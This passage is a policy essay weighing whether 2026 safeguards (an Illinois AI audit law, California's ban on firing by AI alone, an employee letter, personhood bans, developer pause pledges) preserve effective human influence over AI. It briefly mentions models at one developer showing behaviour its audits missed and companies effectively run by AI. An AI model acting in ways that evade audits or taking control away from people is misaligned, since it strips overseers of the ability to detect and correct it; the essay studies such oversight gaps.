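Three developments in 2026 support Jedlička's claim that people will not simply watch. Illinois adopted an AI audit law, California banned employers from firing people based on AI alone, and AI company employees issued a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". All three came before AI had caused widespread job losses, so people were partly responding to what they expected.

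These measures do not guarantee that people keep effective influence. An audit helps people find out what an AI company is doing, but somebody also needs the power to make the company change. The auditors must also be good enough to find the problem. Anthropic's own audits, for example, failed to prepare it for the behaviour its models showed last summer.

California's ban could protect workers if the person making the decision has the time and knowledge to disagree with the AI, but it cannot help someone a firm never hires.

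The employees' letter relies on their bargaining power as workers, which will weaken if AI takes over more of the companies' research and programming. Employees may therefore be better able to demand lasting protections now than in a few years.

These examples raise the possibility that formal safeguards are growing while effective ones shrink. The evidence from earlier cases is mixed:

| Safeguard | Formal change | Evidence of what happens in practice |
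|---|---|---|
| Human review | The EU postponed its oversight duties for high-risk AI | People reviewed a smaller share of code changes at one company |
| Work | California banned firing by AI alone | The employment gap for young US workers in exposed jobs grew, though researchers dispute the cause |
| Human ownership | Four US states banned legal personhood for AI | Nobody appears to have counted the companies that AI effectively runs |
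| Restraint by AI developers | Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause | Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some training |

Only the row on work fits the suggested pattern, and even there the law is about firing while the evidence is mostly about hiring. Human review weakened in both columns. Developers showed some restraint in practice after one of them weakened its formal promise.

California's ban allows a better test. Researchers could plant mistaken dismissals among the AI recommendations that managers check. Repeating this every year in California and in a state without a ban could show whether the law was preserving managers' judgment.

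A law could be worth having even if firms eventually learn to avoid it. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, but if a rule kept experienced people in courts, hospitals and government offices for another ten years, they could train their successors in that time.
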